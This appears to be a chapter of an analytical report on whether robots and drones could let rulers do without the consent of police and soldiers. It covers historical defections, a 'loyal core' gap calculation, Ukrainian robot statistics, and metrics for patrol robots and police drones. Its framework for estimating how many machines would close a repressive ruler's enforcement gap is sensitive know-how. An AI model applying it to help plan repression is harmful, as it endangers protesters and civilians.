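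In May 1944 the German administrator in Denmark, Werner Best, demanded that Danish police guard 57 businesses against sabotage, and they declined. Keeping one guard at each site would have taken about 270 officers, assuming 4.8 officers per post. The force had about 8,000 officers in a country of four million, or 2 per 1,000 people, an ordinary level for peacetime. After a general strike in Copenhagen that summer, the Germans dissolved the force and deported about 2,000 officers, a quarter of them, to concentration camps. They replaced it with an auxiliary force of Danish Nazis and sympathisers, whose brutality soon made it hated.

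The Germans, then, could find some willing replacements, but not a whole police force. Best asked the Danish police to guard the 57 sites, and guarding buildings is among the more plausible jobs for a machine. With enough machines, he would not have needed to ask them to do that, but he would still have needed them, or someone else, for the round-up.

### Cases where enforcers refused

In most uprisings the decisive refusal involved a small part of the state's forces, and sometimes only a few commanders.

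On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and members of factory militias stood ready. Some militiamen had not reported for duty, and the local party and police leaders, without clear orders from Berlin, let the march go ahead. Nobody knows how many of the 8,000 would have fired if ordered to. With roughly nine marchers for every enforcer, the commanders would have needed most of the 8,000 to obey.

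Tunisia's uprising ended on 14 January 2011, when President Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia. That day Samir Tarhouni, who commanded an anti-terrorism police brigade, took about a dozen men to the airport at Tunis and detained relatives of the president's wife who were trying to leave. The men were too few to defeat the president's guard, but by acting at the airport they showed everyone else that the police were no longer reliable. Their role is better established than the popular account that the army chief, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot. Later accounts cast doubt on whether he ever received one.

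In Bangladesh, the police and other forces obeyed for weeks. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in July and August 2024. On the evening of 4 August, the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left the country the next day. She still had enforcers willing to kill, but too few to stop the crowds marching on the capital.

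Nepal is harder to classify. On 8 September 2025 police shot dead at least 19 protesters. The next day crowds burned the parliament and the main government complex, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took control of the streets that night, after he had gone. Its absence had the same effect whether it refused to save him or waited until he had resigned, and it fits the quiet disloyalty that Paine describes.

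A month later, in Madagascar, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army personnel and administration unit, called on the rest of the forces to refuse orders to shoot, and escorted protesters into the centre of the capital. Within days they had taken power. CAPSAT is not an elite fighting unit, but its base is close to the capital, and it had helped to install the same president, Andry Rajoelina, in 2009.

### Cases where enough obeyed

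The Chinese government also met refusals in 1989. When it declared martial law in May, Beijing residents surrounded the army's columns and the troops pulled back. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best units near the capital, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters. He went to prison. The 38th entered Beijing without him on the night of 3 June and did some of the worst killing.

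Estimates of the troops brought to Beijing, from several military regions, run as high as about 200,000. That is close to 20 per 1,000 people in a municipality of some ten million, but it isn't evidence for the rule. The leadership could do without a general, or even a whole army group, because it had called up far more troops than it needed to clear one square, a much larger margin than in Leipzig.

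Iran is the most recent large case. According to Andres Ilves's *After Six Months* (2026), security forces killed thousands of protesters over two days in January 2026, and six months later dozens of prisoners connected with the protests were under sentence of death. Enough people obeyed orders to carry out the killings, but the death toll cannot show how many, because a few hundred men with automatic weapons can kill thousands of people, and a much larger force may stand behind them and never fire.

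The number of enforcers a government needs can also fall quickly once the streets are empty. Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026) reports the police's own count of 6,000 arrests by mid-September. That averages about 25 a day across the country, although the police probably made many of them in the first weeks. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad ushers in a* (2026) shows the search still going on in October. Hunting protesters takes months, but it needs a much smaller force than the few days spent clearing the streets. A ruler with too few loyal enforcers to clear the streets may therefore still have enough to hunt people afterwards.

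| Case | Whose choice mattered most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 1989 | Local commanders of about 8,000 | They let 70,000 people march |
| Tunisia, 2011 | The army, and a police unit of about a dozen | The president fled |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | The army's senior generals | The prime minister fled |
| Nepal, 2025 | The army's leadership | The prime minister resigned |
| Madagascar, 2025 | CAPSAT, one army unit | The unit took power |
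| Beijing, 1989 | Commanders of about 200,000 troops | One refused, and the army cleared the square |
| Iran, 2026 | Security forces, number unknown | They killed thousands in two days |

### What researchers have found about defection

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns that won defections from the security forces were 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not. That figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), because more than half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded overall.

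It also probably overstates the effect of defections. Soldiers watch to see who is winning, as they do in a coup, and some change sides because the ruler is already bound to fall. Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison cannot fully separate these defections from those that caused the fall.

Sharon Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) compares three uprisings that succeeded, in East Germany, Chile and the Philippines, with three that failed, in China, Panama and Kenya. Nepstad concludes that the behaviour of the security forces was the most important difference between the two groups. Six cases are too few for a statistical result, but they usefully include failures. In a later article on the Arab uprisings, Nepstad argues that soldiers weigh what they gain from the regime and whether they expect it to last. Egypt's army abandoned the president, Bahrain's stayed loyal, and Syria's divided,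 which helped turn the uprising into a civil war.

Eva Bellin and Zoltan Barany both study what makes an army stay loyal. Bellin's comparative work on the Middle East emphasises how officers get their jobs. Officers expect to lose everything if the regime falls when the ruler promotes relatives and members of the same sect, but those in an army with its own rules and career paths can imagine a future without the ruler. Crowd size also matters because shooting thousands of ordinary citizens damages an army's cohesion and reputation. Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) covers cases from Iran in 1979 to the Arab uprisings and ranks the influences on generals, with the army's internal cohesion near the top. Conscripts tend to be less reliable than volunteers when ordered to fire on people like themselves.

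Based on this evidence, an assessor can estimate the size of the loyal core by looking at who recruits, promotes and pays each unit, where its members come from, and whether they would have a career under another government. These facts don't provide a formula, but the assessor can use them to set a low and a high estimate for each large unit and add them up. The total will be rough, because officers often do not know what they will do until they have to choose. They also have good reasons to hide their intentions from the ruler, who faces the same difficulty in judging their loyalty and has worse informants than the assessor.

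### The gap machines would have to fill

Machines have to make up the difference between the number of enforcers a task requires and the number who will obey. This difference is usually smaller than the whole force, and sometimes much smaller.

The highest residual human ratio a government can tolerate is the size of its loyal core divided by the number of enforcers it needs. For example, if restoring order in a city of three million during serious unrest takes 10 enforcers per 1,000 residents, the government needs 30,000 enforcers.

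| Loyal core | Gap | Highest ratio that works |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 27,000 | 0.1 |

Machines would need to take over only a tenth of the work in the first row but nine-tenths in the last, including the arrests and the fighting, so a fleet that could keep one ruler in power could be useless to another.

Machines can close a small gap without coercing anyone, by freeing loyal officers from other work so they can make arrests. Suppose guarding buildings, depots and bridges occupies 6,000 of the 30,000, and machines can do all of it with 600 operators and repairers. This frees a net 5,400 people. If the operators and repairers come from the loyal core, the ruler now needs a core of 24,600 instead of 30,000.

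In March 2011, about 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 Emirati police entered Bahrain, which then had a little over 1.2 million people. Their stated job was to protect important installations while Bahrain's own forces cleared the protesters' main camp. Bahrain's army was loyal and might have managed alone, so the foreign forces may not have been decisive. But even 1 or 2 reliable guards per 1,000 inhabitants are useful to a ruler, and machines that could guard a site would serve the same purpose without needing a foreign ally's agreement.

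The size of the loyal core also depends on what the ruler orders. A policeman who will not shoot at students may be willing to guard a power station. If 25,000 officers will guard and patrol but only 2,000 will fire on a crowd, machines that guard and patrol add little, because the ruler already had people for that. To matter, machines must do the work that people refuse to do, or take over other duties from the few who are willing to do it. An assessor should therefore estimate the loyal core separately for each task, or at least for dispersing crowds and making arrests, where refusals are most likely.

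Defectors can also increase the number of enforcers a ruler needs. Soldiers who stay in their barracks only shrink the loyal core, but soldiers who change sides, as in Madagascar, bring their weapons and training with them. A fleet of robots and drones that could replace soldiers at checkpoints might not survive an attack by those same soldiers.

The gap is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either can change it enormously. With a loyal core of 27,000, a required force of 30,000 leaves a gap of 3,000. If the true requirement is 60,000, which is well within the range of the force-density studies, the gap is 33,000, eleven times as large. Reporting a single figure for the gap would imply much more knowledge than anybody has. It is better to calculate the gap at the low and high ends of both estimates, then check whether a given number of machines would close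 it in all of those cases, some, or none.

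## Why battlefield robot figures do not measure policing

An assessor who has estimated the gap needs a number of machines to compare with it. Most published figures come from the war in Ukraine, and they are large and growing fast. But they are mostly counts of deliveries and destruction, and neither is one of the ten tasks for which a ruler needs enforcers.

### What the Ukrainian totals count

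The usual figure for ground robots is the number of missions. It rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* (2026). Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that it was above 30,000 by October. The numbers come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's own combat software.

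In these missions, robots take ammunition, water and food to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described the March missions as "combat and logistical" in *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*, but by September, in *Robots at work* (2026), it classed the whole year's total as logistics and evacuation.

Combat is a small part of what ground robots do. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a battalion of them, and Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95 per cent of the brigade's robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. If every unit had the same mix, August's 25,143 missions would have been accompanied by about 530 combat missions. This estimate is rough, since few brigades have so many robots.

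Evacuation missions do not show whether robots could transport prisoners, who, unlike wounded soldiers, may not want to reach the destination. The missions also need more people than the totals suggest. *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) describes the robots as working in place of military personnel, and they do replace the soldiers who would otherwise have walked the route. But a Ukrainian soldier told Small Wars Journal (2025) that evacuating the wounded also takes distraction manoeuvres, artillery and drones, all of which need crews.

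Totals for flying drones count destruction, so they leave out anyone who obeyed an order. *Machines Instead of People* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reports more than 200,000 confirmed strikes in June. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to attack drones between January and late October. If the other months resembled June, there was one casualty for every six or seven strikes, presumably because many strikes hit equipment or missed the people nearby.

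### A target measured in casualties

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, has a benchmark of more than 200 Russian casualties per square kilometre, which he calls "a level of losses at which further advance becomes impossible". *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he put the figure for the Donetsk region at 156.

The target makes sense for an army trying to stop an invasion. Police work succeeds when a living person complies. A machine that shot everyone who approached a checkpoint would do very well on Fedorov's measure, yet it would fail at guarding a gate, because the people with permission to enter could not get in either. A measure closer to policing would be

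compliance rate = people who obeyed and came to no harm ÷ people who received an order

If a robot gives orders to 200 people, and 150 obey unhurt, 40 walk away and 10 are injured, its rate is 150/200, or 0.75. The Ukrainian totals give neither the number of people who received orders nor the number who obeyed unhurt.

Some rulers, admittedly, would settle for destruction. In a massacre like Iran's in January 2026, armed drones could presumably do some of the killing without a soldier on the spot who is willing to shoot. Battlefield figures are evidence about that danger, but they are much weaker evidence about whether robots could search flats, check papers and hold prisoners for the same government the following week.

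### How a street differs from a front line

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers because of who they are. A rifleman is a lawful target even while asleep, but not after surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight. Police have to justify force by what a person is doing, and they usually begin by being visibly present and giving spoken orders. Human rights law requires force to be absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

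A machine can often infer whether someone is a combatant from a uniform, a vehicle or a position on a map. Judging conduct is harder, since one person can threaten, hesitate and give up within ten seconds. Even in war, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without putting civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. Police routinely deal with civilians, including people who are injured or giving themselves up.

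The setting also makes recognition easier in war. Livingstone reports that in some sectors at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026). Hardly anyone walks about there by choice, so a moving figure is probably a soldier, whereas someone on a city street is probably a civilian going to work.

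This changes what an accuracy figure means. Suppose a machine recognises 99 per cent of armed attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The numbers of people below are invented.

| | Emptied front line | Crowded street |
|---|---|---|
| People in view | 100 | 10,000 |
| Armed attackers among them | 90 | 10 |
| Attackers flagged | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| Harmless people flagged | 0.1 | 99.9 |
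| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | 9% |

The machine is equally accurate in both places, but on the street ten of every eleven people it flags are harmless. An assessor who sees "99 per cent accurate in combat" therefore also needs to know what share of the people in view were threats.

Armies can also treat robots as expendable. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Six robots were lost trying to reach him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. The rescue was well worth the lost robots, but a success rate of one in seven would be far too low for guarding a gate.

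Most missions go better than that. A commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that the unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. If guard robots were lost at that rate per 12-hour shift, a post guarded day and night would lose one about every 15 days, and the 57 sites that the Germans wanted guarded in Denmark would together lose nearly four a day. Losses would surely be lower in a city nobody was shelling, but a lost guard robot leaves its post unguarded until a replacement arrives, whereas a lost supply robot means one missed delivery.

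An army that loses its robots can also send people again, which a ruler whose enforcers had refused orders could not do. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that these losses forced Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213, so the two counts must either define a loss differently or conflict.

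Battlefield missions are also short, while policing is continuous. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired on targets. Commandos had raided the same spit in 2024 and then withdrawn. Neither raid required anyone to keep order there afterward.

The number of missions is far larger than the number of posts they could cover continuously. Covering one post throughout August takes 744 hours. If the average mission lasted four hours, which is a guess, the 25,143 missions that month came to about 100,600 hours, enough for only 135 posts. If every mission took 12 hours, as one evacuation near Pokrovsk did, the total would still cover only about 405. One armed robot held a position for more than a month, but a single long deployment is weak evidence about thousands of ordinary missions.

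### Definitions built around targets

Official definitions of autonomous weapons have the same military focus. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group that meets in Geneva, similarly describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

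The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of the preceding debate, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how delegates had also argued about the word "lethal". Under the drafts, using a weapon only to injure does not exclude it from the definition.

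These definitions suit a debate about who decides to kill, but like rankings by autonomy, they are a poor guide to whether a ruler still needs consent. UNITED24 Media mentions the Droid TW-12.7, an armed ground robot. On one remotely operated mission, according to its manufacturer, it kept going through five drone strikes before a sixth disabled it. If a person picks every target, a robot like this falls outside both definitions, however many reluctant soldiers it replaces. An unarmed robot that follows people and records their names also falls outside them, because it attacks nobody. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles fits both definitions but is useless for policing.

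### Whether the Geneva talks cover police

The group's work does not cover ordinary policing, because it falls under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on the conduct of war. States amended the treaty in 2001 to include civil wars but expressly left out riots and other internal disturbances. Rules made in Geneva could therefore apply to a government fighting an armed rebellion, but not to the same government dispersing an unarmed crowd.

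The experts' work stays within those limits, and its prohibitions rest on humanitarian law. When the chair presented the final report, he tied human control to compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. The December 2025 draft had referred more broadly to international law, humanitarian law in particular. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, also lists practice workshops for delegates, all with scenarios set in armed conflict.

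In November the review conference ended with a pledge to hold more talks aimed at developing new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Unless governments change the convention's scope, its rules will not apply to domestic policing, though human rights law will.

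The talks could still affect policing indirectly. In August the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons designed to attack people might spread to law enforcement, and asked for a ban on any that a person's presence can trigger. The draft contained no such ban, though one would have left armies with fewer of these weapons to pass on to the police. As things stand, any future treaty reports are unlikely to list police machines, so an assessor will have to look for them in budgets and purchase records.

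### What carries over from war

War does improve several abilities that a domestic force could use, including navigation. The robot near Pokrovsk travelled about 12 kilometres each way on a route that commanders thought too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. City streets are smoother, but a police robot has to get through doors and up stairs, and *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) lists buildings, along with trenches and debris, among the things that stop or slow ground robots.

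Battlefield experience with resisting jamming, or radio interference, applies more fully to policing. The Pokrovsk robot briefly lost communications after a drone hit it but still brought the casualty back. Protesters rarely have military jammers, but mutinous soldiers might, so this experience would matter most to a ruler whose own army had changed sides.

Battlefield figures for supply apply almost unchanged to a civil emergency, because robots would carry the same kinds of loads. Bidochko reports that monthly robot deliveries in the 3rd Assault Brigade grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. A government could use such robots to stock checkpoints and free loyal drivers for other duties.

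Repair and operating skills also last beyond the war. Small Wars Journal describes workshops along the front where engineers modify their robots, and a former software engineer in one unit who wrote custom software for them. The industry is growing as well. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, more than 22,000 ground robots had been contracted in 2026 by August, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. But the people who have these skills can refuse to use them against their neighbours.

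Operator training seems to be spreading quickly. Khomenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* that the number of Ukrainian units with ground robots nearly doubled in early 2026. Monthly missions rose by 87 per cent between January and May, so the average unit probably ran no more missions than before, and the growth came from new units learning to use the machines. Experience has not eliminated mistakes. The 92nd Brigade's unit lost two robots, one of them because of operator error.

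Armies also get used to delegating. Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line personnel by the end of 2026. *Meanwhile in Ukraine* stresses that this is one corps's ambition, not national policy. Bidochko recounts that officers there told an interviewer robots had cut paperwork and let units coordinate directly, without waiting for approval from the hierarchy. In a force used for repression, fewer approvals would mean fewer people with a chance to object, though junior officers who can decide more for themselves are also freer to refuse.

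Ukraine's shortage of soldiers comes closest to testing the argument about consent. Livingstone reports that roughly 200,000 troops were absent without leave in January 2026 and about two million men were evading mobilisation. Most of the absentees were presumably trying to stay alive rather than refusing to shoot fellow citizens, but the army had to fight without them in either case. It has made up for some of the missing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery, but it still relies on soldiers. Front-line units are often at 50 to 60 per cent of their full strength, and some are as low as 30 per cent.

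## Measuring guarding and patrolling

Of the ten enforcement tasks, watching, patrolling and guarding a gate are the ones machines come closest to doing alone. They consist mostly of looking and moving about, and only occasionally require force. Police in several countries already use machines for parts of these tasks on ordinary streets, so the evidence does not have to come from war.

### Six things to count

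| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unaided hours | Hours on post during which nobody steers, moves, restarts or escorts the machine |
| Interventions per 100 hours | Times a person had to do one of those things × 100 ÷ hours of operation |
| Detection rate | Incidents the machine reported ÷ all incidents that happened |
| False alarms | Alarms with nothing behind them, per 100 hours |
| Time to physical response | Minutes from the start of an incident until someone or something arrives that can stop it |
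| Officers withdrawn | Officers who used to cover the post and now neither cover it nor stand by for it |

Even a low intervention rate adds up when many machines run all day. Machines at the 57 sites that the Germans wanted guarded in Denmark would together run for 1,368 hours a day, so at two interventions per 100 hours they would need help about 27 times a day. False alarms also take up officers' time. If a robot raises ten a night and an officer spends 20 minutes on each, they take more than three hours of a shift.

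Missed incidents are the hardest to count, because a machine leaves no record of an intruder it fails to detect. To count them, evaluators have to stage intrusions at times the operators don't know about, or have a second observer watch the same place.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

Hangzhou's 15 wheeled robots are a good case for these measures, since both the maker and the police have published figures.

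SUPCON, the maker, gives the robots' hours as 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Luo and Li (2026) report in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, a local press article, that they work from 7:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., with a midday break to charge, and average more than nine hours a day on post. At nine hours a day, 15 robots would have worked about 18,500 hours between 1 May and mid-September. By then they had issued more than 230,000 warnings, or about one every five minutes, up from the total of 170,000 that Reuters reported in August. In June, People's Daily Online reported a much higher rate of one every minute and 43 seconds. Riders may have become more careful since then, or the robots may not go out every day, in which case they worked fewer hours than estimated here.

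Cao Hui, who runs SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters that the robots move between preset positions without remote control and that traffic police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. AsiaOne, which carried the interview, reported that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the cameras and radar. The number of interventions per 100 hours would therefore be especially interesting, but the company did not give Reuters that figure.

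Its claimed accuracy of more than 95 per cent counts misses and false alarms together. If one rider in 20 breaks a rule, a machine that never flags anyone is right 95 per cent of the time.

The closest figure for officers withdrawn is a claim in Luo and Li's report that the robots have reduced the police workload at key junctions by 30 to 50 per cent at peak times. Wang Yinghui, a deputy squadron leader, said in the report that officers can use the time to drink some water, recover a little and concentrate on emergencies. This implies that they remain at or near the junction. When People's Daily Online visited one crossing, an officer was directing traffic on one side and a robot on the other.

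The most useful missing figure is the share of riders who ignored all three warnings, because people would still have to deal with those riders. If 1 per cent ignored them, a few officers could handle the city's remaining cases from an office, but if 30 per cent did, the robots would mostly be producing case files for people to work through.

### Why a fall in offences does not show replacement

Even if SUPCON is right that helmetless riding and stop-line violations fell by more than 40 per cent, the robots may not have caused all of the fall. They started work during the May Day holiday, when the area around West Lake is full of visitors, and there may have been fewer inexperienced riders in later months. The police could also have run a helmet campaign at the same time.

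A comparison group can change whether police drones appear to help. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah 2026), a review for Berkeley's police oversight board, compared clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, before and after San Francisco's police began using drones. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police used drones a lot, the average rate rose by 3.3 percentage points in the year before the drones and 3.9 in the year after. Clearance rates improved more for crimes with little or no drone use, where the yearly rise went from 1.2 points to 7.1.

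Maftah warns that these figures are descriptive and cannot show cause, and notes that arson, which jumped by 17.9 points, drove the comparison group's result. Without arson, the comparison group's yearly rise shrank by 0.9 points, and the drones look mildly helpful again. Because the conclusion depends on whether arson is included, the figures are weak evidence for or against the drones.

A second problem is that, even if the robots accounted for all of the 40 per cent, this would show only that people behave better near a robot, as they do near speed cameras. It would not show whether the junction still needs an officer, which the police can find out only by taking the officer away.

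A better trial would randomly assign each junction a robot alone, an officer alone, both, or neither. Fixed cameras would count offences at every junction, so the results would not depend on the robots' own counts. The trial would have to run for months so that the novelty of the robots could wear off. The robot would have replaced the officer for that task if junctions with only a robot had as few offences as those with only an officer, and if someone followed up the riders who refused to stop without taking officers away from other work.

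San Francisco's police designed a randomized trial of drones, *Trial Phoenix* (Coles 2026). For each eligible call, a pilot flips a coin to decide whether a drone handles it, and a second district without drones serves as a further control. The planned outcomes include how long callers wait, how long a call takes to clear, and how it ends. All the calls are low-priority, so the trial will provide little evidence about confrontations, but the same method would work for junctions, gates and patrol routes.

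### Patrol robots and humanoids

A demonstration can also need more people than the job did before, which puts the residual human ratio above 1. This happened in October, in a test of a DEEP Robotics humanoid robot that Wang Haifeng (2026) described in the Hangzhou newspaper *Dushi Kuaibao*. At nine in the morning, traffic officers were already managing three crossings at the junction. Company staff arrived half an hour later and spent another half an hour getting the robot ready. An employee then steered it over the zebra crossing and back, after which it reminded riders about helmets and told people to step back behind the line.

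A humanoid based on the same model joined a four-point patrol team at the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, reports the company's claim that it can patrol preset routes and cover the blind spots of fixed cameras. A marathon seems a reasonable place to start because the route is known, but the 36,000 runners are unusually cooperative because they want to follow it.

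Singapore's police have gone further with routine patrols. *Unmanned, but never without a human touch* (Tan, 2026), an article from the home affairs ministry, describes wheeled patrol robots that navigate by themselves, carry all-round cameras and a defibrillator, and connect members of the public to an officer by video. The police plan to put them in more terminals at Changi Airport and at some public transport stations from 2027. Drones began patrols in May 2026, and a robotic arm in each drone's base changes its equipment. The force is also testing an uncrewed patrol boat whose remote operators can question and warn nearby vessels. If a vessel ignores the warning, a crewed boat presumably has to respond.

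The government also wants a humanoid working beside officers by 2028. AsiaOne's *Home Team aims to deploy first humanoid robot alongside officers by 2028* (2026) lists possible jobs, including shutting valves at chemical leaks, collecting evidence after explosions, and routine searches of prison cells. Edwin Tong, the minister who opened the development centre, said the aim was to augment officers, not to replace them. He also said that the services could not rely on "sheer numbers alone" because their workforce was ageing. Both statements can be sincere. If the robots work, the number of vacancies the prisons and police leave open in the 2030s will show whether they replace anyone. Searching cells is an enforcement task, although an empty cell is much easier to search than a prisoner.

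New York's experience was worse. For half of 2023, a 400-pound robot with cameras and a help button monitored the Times Square subway station. The mayor, Eric Adams, praised it for taking "no bathroom breaks, no meal breaks", but Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports that observers complained it rarely left its charging pad and was rarely without a human companion. The city did not bring it back after the trial. An escorted robot works no unaided hours, however long its battery lasts, and it requires an additional officer. Critics also noted that the station already had surveillance cameras. Evaluators should therefore check whether a camera and an intercom on the wall would have worked as well before they credit a slow-moving robot with deterring crime.

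That robot came from Knightscope, a Californian company that rents similar machines to private clients such as shopping centres and car parks. Robots could most plausibly replace commercial guards, because many of them are instructed to observe, report and leave any struggle to the police. A robot that does this reliably has replaced the guard for the client's purposes, but the struggle is still left to police, who could refuse a ruler's orders. Contracts for security robots are therefore good evidence of how long the robots work without human help and how often they raise false alarms, but poor evidence of whether a ruler could do without the consent of soldiers and police.

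Police robots with more dramatic uses may work very few hours. The Los Angeles Police Department (2025) reported deploying its robot dog once in each of the last two quarters of 2024, both times in incidents involving armed, barricaded suspects. Neither deployment was a patrol, though the robot may well have protected officers.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

American police have much better data on drones that fly to emergency calls, an approach usually called "drone as first responder". CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, sets out the steps. Staff listen to incoming calls and choose suitable ones. A pilot, either on site or remote, launches the drone from a fixed location, and trained staff watch the video and tell officers what they see. The drone then returns to charge, and someone logs the flight. Some forces are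 automating the launch. Miami Beach is testing a system in which the location signal from an officer's body camera can bring a drone to a traffic stop without a pilot.

The first randomised trial of drones as first responders took place in Montgomery County, Maryland, between December 2025 and April 2026. According to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, the criminologist Scott Mourtgos found that drones reached the scene a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, against 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. In 19.5 per cent of the 652 deployments, the pilot decided that nobody needed to attend in person. Response times also improved on calls that got no drone, which suggests that the drones freed some officers for other calls.

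Montgomery County's own figures look much faster. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) gave an average arrival time of just over one minute, and FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch in Baltimore County, also in Maryland, has since repeated a figure of 54 seconds. The most likely explanation is that Mourtgos timed from the call, while the shorter times probably start at launch. *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* (Cree, 2026) reports that Tucson began a one-year pilot this month and expects its drones to arrive within two to three minutes. Nobody can compare that with Montgomery's times without knowing when the timing starts.

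Claims about how often drones arrive first have a similar problem. In *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*, the manufacturer Skydio reports that the drone arrived before patrol officers on 73 per cent of dispatched calls, while DroneXL (2026) reports that it arrived first on about half of flights. These figures could both be true, because the Los Angeles Police Department's *Drone as First Responder* page explains that drones also fly at the request of officers already at a scene, and a drone can't arrive first on those flights.

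The share of calls closed without an officer comes closer to measuring replacement, and it varies a lot. Police1 reported the Los Angeles police's figure, which is based on about 3,000 flights. The figure for Pearland, Texas, is an estimate from experience by the former officer who started the programme there, given in *Drone Debrief* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The other two figures come from drone makers: Brinc's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) on Schenectady, New York, and a Skydio guide on Lakewood, Colorado.

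| Police force | Closed without an officer | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10% | Police1 |
| Montgomery County, since 2023 | 15% | FOP Lodge 4 |
| Montgomery County, trial | 19.5% | University of South Carolina |
| Pearland | 24–25% | FAA |
| Schenectady | about 33% (497 calls, 1,529 flights) | Brinc |
| Lakewood | 41% | Skydio |

The drone makers report the highest figures, and they may have picked their best customers. The figures also depend on the kind of call. A force that sends drones to noise complaints will close more calls from the air than one that sends them to armed robberies, and Police1 notes that the Los Angeles police did not disclose the types of calls.

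Even a high percentage may free few officers. In the Montgomery trial, 19.5 per cent of 652 deployments is about 127 calls in five months, or less than one a day. If each call would have taken two officers an hour, the drones saved under two officer-hours a day, which is less than a single pilot's shift. The trial presumably withheld drones from some calls, so a full service would save more. It could also need fewer staff. Montgomery's rules currently require a pilot on a roof to keep the drone in sight, but Mourtgos hopes to study launch pods that would remove the need for a rooftop pilot on every flight.

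### From seeing to acting

Most calls that drones resolve without an officer require no action. For example, a caller reports a gun, the camera shows a lighter, and the police stay away. If somebody has to be stopped, an officer has to do it. Chula Vista, California, pioneered the use of drones to respond to calls. By 2020 its drones had made it unnecessary to send patrol units to 589 calls and had assisted in 322 arrests by helping officers find people, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020).

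Whether guarding works often depends on the delay between seeing an intruder and acting. In Montgomery County, the drone's camera typically arrived nearly eight minutes before the patrol. Someone who needs five minutes to break into a depot and leave will be gone before officers arrive, even if a drone is overhead. The drone may be able to follow the thief, which makes an arrest more likely, but the goods will already have been taken from the depot. Stronger doors can help by giving officers more time to get there.

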